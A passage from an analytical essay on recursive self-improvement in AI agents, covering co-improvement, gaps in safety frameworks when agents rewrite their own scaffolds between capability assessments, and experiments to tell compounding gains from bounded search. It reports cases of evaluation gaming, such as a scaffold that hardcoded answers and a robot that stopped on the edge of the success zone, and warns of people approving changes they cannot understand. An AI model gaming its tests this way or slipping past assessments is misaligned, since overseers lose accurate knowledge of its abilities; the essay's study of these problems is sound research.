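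They argue that people and AI should find the next breakthrough sooner together than either would alone, because they are currently good at different things. They say past breakthroughs took both new data and new methods, which people found only after many dead ends. For instance, image recognition improved sharply once researchers had both ImageNet, a huge set of labelled pictures, and AlexNet, a neural network that could learn from it. Working together is also safer, they argue, because people who take part at every step have more chances to notice a badly chosen goal and change direction.

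The evidence from mid-2026 fits the claim about different strengths. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but had poor research judgement, and an experienced researcher could have supplied better judgement. Weston and Foerster's claim that co-improvement is faster than autonomous research remains a prediction, because they report no experiment that compares the two.

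One likely objection to co-improvement is that researchers already work with AI this way. Weston and Foerster reply that today's models are useful research partners mostly as a by-product of general progress, and that skills improve faster when developers target them. That is plausible, and coding is a good precedent. But co-improvement then only changes what laboratories emphasize in training, which is a smaller departure from current practice than the contrast with self-improvement suggests.

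A more serious objection to co-improvement is that people will become the slow part. By Amdahl's law, if human work takes up a fifth of a project's time, AI can never make the project more than five times as fast. A laboratory that dropped the human steps could then overtake one that kept them. Once people's judgement took more time than it saved, co-improvement would no longer be the faster route, and competition would soon push laboratories to abandon it. The objection is weak for present self-rewriting agents, because a person could have reviewed the DGM's six edits a day without slowing the run much.

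People could also stay in the loop without providing any oversight, by approving changes too complicated for them to understand. Weston and Foerster hope that people will learn alongside the AI. That could help, but people would have to keep up with systems that the two expect to surpass humans at every task by a large margin.

Finally, the two routes may produce the same kind of system, since Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. An AI that is excellent at proposing ideas and designing experiments with people has most of the skills it would need to do so without them. Weston and Foerster also want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions. But if AI surpasses people at everything, people will be necessary only because laws or institutions require it, and the essay offers no plan for creating such requirements.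 Its best argument is therefore that, before that point, a slower and better-understood process would leave more time to solve safety problems.

### Rules that watch for retraining

The large AI companies have safety frameworks that set out when they must test a model for dangerous abilities. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that these frameworks have a gap. The companies already test models with good scaffolds, but on their reading of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks, the main trigger for a new assessment is an event in training, such as the end of a training run or a jump in the computing power behind a model. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between assessments, its abilities may grow without triggering a new one.

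Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether the scaffold is expanding itself. A loop that only makes more attempts with the same tools would be less concerning than one that writes new tools and keeps them.

A rule tied to training could miss systems like the DGM, whose gains involved no training. But unless a rewritten scaffold is better than the one assessors used, it adds no danger that they missed. The DGM only caught up with public agents, so a competent assessor would already have seen roughly what the model could do. AIDE² is more worrying in this respect because it beat an expert-built agent. Still, these experiments suggest that the gap in the rules has been modest so far.

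The recommendation would also produce many false alarms, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent can gain new tools and still level off. They have not yet tested the hypothesis behind the recommendation. A company also could not run a full assessment after every edit, because one small experiment can produce 80 agents in two weeks and human engineers change scaffolds all the time. A more practical rule might require a new assessment whenever an agent's score on a held-out test has risen by a set amount since the last assessment, whatever the cause.

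Anthropic's threshold for AI research automation, a doubling of the pace of progress, already works somewhat like this. A better scaffold that sped up the company's research would count as much as a better model, so the threshold doesn't have the flaw that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe. But it gives a late warning, because research speeds up only after people have started using the new scaffold. The pace of research is also hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic. A record of scaffold changes would give an earlier but much less clear warning.

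The frameworks that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite date from April 2025 for OpenAI, April 2026 for Google DeepMind and July 2026 for Anthropic, and some company practices have changed since. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This delays a new model's use in building its successor and gives staff time to find problems first. But the rule applies only to new models, so it would impose no wait on an agent that rewrote its scaffold around a model already in use, and 14 days is about as long as the DGM's whole run on SWE-bench.

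## Observations that would tell the two readings apart

The figures that papers usually report can't show whether the gains of a self-rewriting scaffold will keep growing or soon level off, because both readings predict those figures.

Any search that keeps its best results will raise a benchmark score, whether or not it gets better at searching. A curve of the best score so far can never fall, and a score capped at 100% has to flatten eventually. The number of accepted edits is also weak evidence, because luck alone would produce about four in a run as long as AIDE²'s. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates that the best score in such a run would rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise even if every edit were useless. If that standard deviation is three points, an agent that hasn't improved would gain 7.5 points, and its average gain on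 a fresh test would be zero. The calculation assumes that each agent's luck is independent, which is only roughly true when all of them take the same test.

Gains within a single run are also hard to interpret, because the improver and the agent it works on change together. Suppose an early improver adds 10 points to agent A and a later improver adds 80 points to agent B, which started from the same score. The later improver may be better, or B may just have been easier to fix. Chen and colleagues prove that if each agent always comes with its own improver, no number of such runs can separate these explanations. To separate them, an experimenter has to give both improvers the same agent.

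### Seven more informative observations

| Observation | Feedback-loop reading | Bounded-search reading | Known so far | What could produce it falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved agents win ignition tests | They keep winning, one generation after another | They beat crude improvers, then tie | A few single wins and one inconclusive test; no series | A weak first improver |
| Stronger models remove a larger share of their failures | The share rises with each model | The share stays flat or falls | Mixed | Leaked tests, or a starting scaffold that handicaps the stronger model |
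| Each point of held-out gain costs less than the last | Cost falls for many rounds | Cost rises | Cost rose in AIDE², but its improver never changed | A model upgrade or price cut during the run |
| More tasks become solvable at all with the model fixed | The number keeps rising as the agent builds tools | It rises, then stops | Agents beat some games only after writing tools | Stored answers, or more attempts |
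| The loop beats equal-compute random search by a growing margin | The margin keeps growing | The margin stops growing, or never appears | Wins on some tasks and losses on others | Unequal compute |
| Gains reach model training | Better agents train better models, which make better agents | Gains stay in the scaffold | Small experiments only | A larger training budget, or a recipe that people supplied |
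| Human input per cycle falls | It falls while held-out gains continue | People must keep supplying goals and tests | Companies report more automation, but not this figure | Repairs that nobody counted, or people who stopped checking |

### How large an ignition test must be

Few researchers have compared improvers fairly. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claim a better improver, but only four gave an old and a new improver the same starting points and budgets. The new improver did better in three of the four. In MetaRSI, for example, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. In the fourth, STOP, the result depended on the base model.

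These results favour the feedback-loop reading, but each covers a narrow range of improvers, and researchers were testing their own systems. AIDE²'s inconclusive ignition test illustrates another problem, which is the number of runs. Suppose that results within each arm vary with standard deviation σ, and that the true difference between the arms is δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an experimenter needs about

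runs per arm ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the two chosen risks.

| True difference between the improvers | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 2.3 standard deviations | 3 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16 |
| Half a standard deviation | 64 |
| A fifth of a standard deviation | 400 |

With three runs per arm, AIDE²'s test could reliably detect only differences above about 3.1 standard deviations. A formula that treats the standard deviation as known gives a threshold of about 2.3, which is too low because three runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation.

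If final grades in AIDE² varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 0.03, which is two-fifths of the main run's total gain. Detecting a gap of 0.005 would take 64 runs per arm. At the main run's pace, each 50-step run would take about four days, so the whole test would need about 500 days of running time, though many runs could go in parallel.

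Cheaper self-revision loops would make large tests practical. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) describes an agent that revises itself by reading records of its earlier revisions, without attempting any benchmark tasks. Ten generations cost $4.03 with DeepSeek models and produced two agents. Testing both on 120 SWE-bench tasks cost about another $4. At those prices, an ignition test with 64 runs per arm would cost roughly $1,000 in model fees.

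Yang and colleagues compared their full system with a version in which the starting agent made every revision. The full system's agents solved about two more of the 120 tasks with GPT models, and three or four more with DeepSeek models. Luck could easily explain both gaps. The comparison also isn't an ignition test, because after the first generation the two versions were revising different agents.

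A fair test must also restore the old improver properly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends going back to an earlier memory snapshot if the improver keeps its knowledge in memory, and to earlier code if it keeps its knowledge in code, while keeping the base model, tools and budget the same. Otherwise, an ordinary model upgrade could make the later improver look better.

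A win over the old improver is also weaker evidence if that improver was crude, as it was in the hyperagents experiments. Showing that gains compound would take a series of wins, each backed by enough runs. Three handovers, each with two arms of 16 runs, would take 96 runs.

### Holding the model fixed and adding tools one at a time

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues designed an experiment to find out whether a better scaffold lets a frozen model solve new tasks or only solves the same tasks sooner. They did not run it. The same model would work with four scaffolds:

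- S0: the agent has no tools.
- S1: it can run tests.
- S2: it can also search or retrieve code.
- S3: it can write its own tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every scaffold would face the same tasks, and the agent would complete every round even after passing, unlike in the researchers' earlier experiment.

They would record the average gain per round and pass@k, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Their hypothesis predicts that with S0, S1 and S2, the gains will shrink and pass@k will level off. Pass@k should level off higher with a scaffold that extends what the agent can do. Only with S3 could that level rise during a run. The hypothesis would fail if pass@k were the same for all four scaffolds, or if gains faded in the same way with every scaffold, as they do when people edit code.

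The number of attempts matters a great deal. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a new tool raises an agent's chance of solving a task from 1% to 20% per attempt. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 5% to 67%, and the tool seems to have made an impossible task possible. But even without the tool, the agent would almost certainly have solved the task at least once in 500 attempts. An experiment with few attempts would therefore make greater efficiency look like new ability.

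This experiment is now affordable. Making 500 attempts of four rounds each, for each of 55 tasks with each of four scaffolds, would take 440,000 rounds. Yang and colleagues paid about two cents per task with a cheap model. If each round cost the same, the total would be about $9,400, less than half the cost of the DGM's run on SWE-bench. A leading model would cost much more.

An improvement from S0 to S2 wouldn't favour either reading, because people supply those tools. S3's pass@k should keep rising long after S2's has levelled off if the feedback-loop reading is right, but rise modestly and then plateau if the bounded-search reading is right. For a fair comparison, S2 would need the same spending as S3.

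The S3 agent could also cheat by storing answers in its tools. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found an extreme case of a scaffold fitted to its test. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite scaffolds for smaller models on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. With the smallest model, success on the tasks used for the search rose from zero to 100%, but the final scaffold never called the model. It was a 503-line program with a table of where objects are usually found and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. More tasks had become solvable with the model fixed, even though the model played no part in solving them. Testing the finished tools on new kinds of tasks would expose stored answers like these.

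*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest existing evidence. It reports results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. With Claude Opus 4.8, agents that could rewrite their scaffold while playing averaged 77.5, compared with 43.3 for agents with a fixed scaffold. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the averages were 38.2 and 21.1. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 100 after writing its own tools and no more than 11.8 in any other set-up.

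This supports the idea that an agent with a frozen model can extend its own abilities. But each agent had a budget of 2,000 game actions, not hundreds of attempts, so the fixed scaffold might eventually have succeeded too. The budget also excluded the compute used to write tools. And the agents adapted their scaffolds to one game at a time, so the experiment doesn't test whether the new tools would help elsewhere.

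### Random search with the same budget

Self-rewriting is worth little if random search could get the same result for the same money. In the simplest version of random search, an unchanging improver writes many independent rewrites of the starting agent and keeps the best. Its returns diminish quickly. If the quality of the rewrites follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If self-rewriting compounds, its lead over random search should therefore grow with the budget.

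But an ordinary evolutionary search can also do better, because it builds on its earlier successes. The comparison therefore needs an arm in which a fixed improver builds on the best agents so far and spends as much as the full loop. The DGM's ablation included a fixed improver of this kind, but that arm cost less than half as much as the full system. Only 37% of the studies in Chen and colleagues' census matched the budget of any comparison method.

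Wang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1 to compare scaffold rewriting with simple methods given the same budget. Each method got five rounds or attempts. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three models. When the agents had test results, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
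| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revising the solution repeatedly | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Simple methods performed best in both conditions. An evolved scaffold could still be the better choice, because it can be reused on new tasks without repeating the search. But when Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks and tested them on 34 others, the average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

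This is serious evidence against scaffold evolution on that benchmark, though five rounds give improvements little time to compound. Terminal-Bench may also be a poor test, since models already do well on it with a single command-line tool. In long strategy and simulation games, agents that rewrote their scaffolds beat agents that only revised their play, by 13% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4, even though both started with scaffolds that the models' developers had built.

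Other comparisons are mixed too. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that two simple methods matched or beat more elaborate ones in every area tested. In scaffold design, noisy tests led all the automated searches to choose designs that did worse than a plain majority vote. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) found that an improver did worse when it could see all its earlier designs than when it ignored them, though an evolutionary approach helped.

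*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a search for better ways to train a small language model outperformed independent sampling once it could build on the results of its first batch of ideas. The comparison covered only three batches of 80 ideas. It is good evidence that feedback from experiments helps, but a system can use that feedback without getting any better at finding improvements.

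Ding and colleagues offer a way to separate real gains from extra computing and overfitting. They test the starting scaffold with as much computing as the evolved one uses, and the evolved scaffold with its detected shortcuts disabled. If S is a scaffold's score, then

gain from extra computing = S(start, more computing) − S(start)

gain from overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts disabled)

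remaining gain = S(evolved, shortcuts disabled) − S(start, more computing)

In the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. The remaining third or so is an upper limit, because the method doesn't account for undetected shortcuts. In two of the SWE-bench experiments, the method attributed none of the gain to overfitting or extra computing, yet the evolved scaffold did worse than the starting one on held-out tasks.

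### Costs, stronger models and the wider loop

If the feedback-loop reading is right, each further point of held-out gain should cost less than the last for a while. In AIDE²'s main run, each further point cost more, but the improver stayed the same throughout. Chen and colleagues describe a sharp slowdown in ECG-RSI, a system that revises how it makes training data. Over three rounds, its error rate on the tasks that guided it fell from 40% to 21%, while successive gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then 0.38. Future experiments should count tokens and computing time as well as dollars, because a price cut could make a slowing loop appear to speed up.

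A fair test of whether stronger models gain more from the loop would need tasks newer than all the models, because a recent model may have been trained on an old benchmark's solutions. The comparison also depends on the starting scaffold. When Srikanth and colleagues gave AIDE²'s agents larger budgets and stronger models, 48 of the starting agent's runs on ALE-Bench ended early because its growing prompts no longer fit in the model's context window. Part of the evolved agent's advantage there came from avoiding this fault.

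The bounded-search reading's central assumption is that the ceiling S* is fixed, which would no longer hold if the loop reached model training. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) shows how to test the first half of such a loop. An agent edits the code that trains a model, and the original code then gets the same hardware, twelve hours and evaluation, so a win must come from the agent's changes, not from extra resources. Testing the second half would mean putting the better model inside the agent and checking whether the agent's next changes were better too.

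Human input is harder to measure. A useful count would include the hours people spend choosing goals, writing tests and repairing the system. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that needed about two human repairs for every change it accepted. Its robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds, because it had learned to stop exactly on the edge of the zone the evaluator counted as success. Human input can also fall because people stop checking, so a fall is informative only if performance on held-out tests keeps improving.

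### What should change each side's mind

Someone who holds the bounded-search reading should reconsider if new improvers won several ignition tests in a row, starting against one that engineers had already tuned, and the margins didn't shrink. The tests would need equal spending and new tasks, and a single win over a crude improver should count for little. A steady rise in pass@k with S3, long after S2 had levelled off, would also be strong evidence against this reading if the new tools worked on unfamiliar tasks.

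The feedback-loop reading would be in doubt if new improvers only tied with their predecessors in tests large enough to detect an advantage of half a standard deviation. A full loop that did no better than a fixed improver as both budgets grew tenfold would also be strong evidence against it. Supporters could fairly reply that the base model was too weak, so researchers would have to repeat the tests with a much stronger one. If the results were the same, that reply would be much less convincing.

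If new improvers kept winning but by smaller margins each time, it would mainly matter how quickly the margins shrank. Estimating that rate would take at least three handovers, because two margins give only one ratio.
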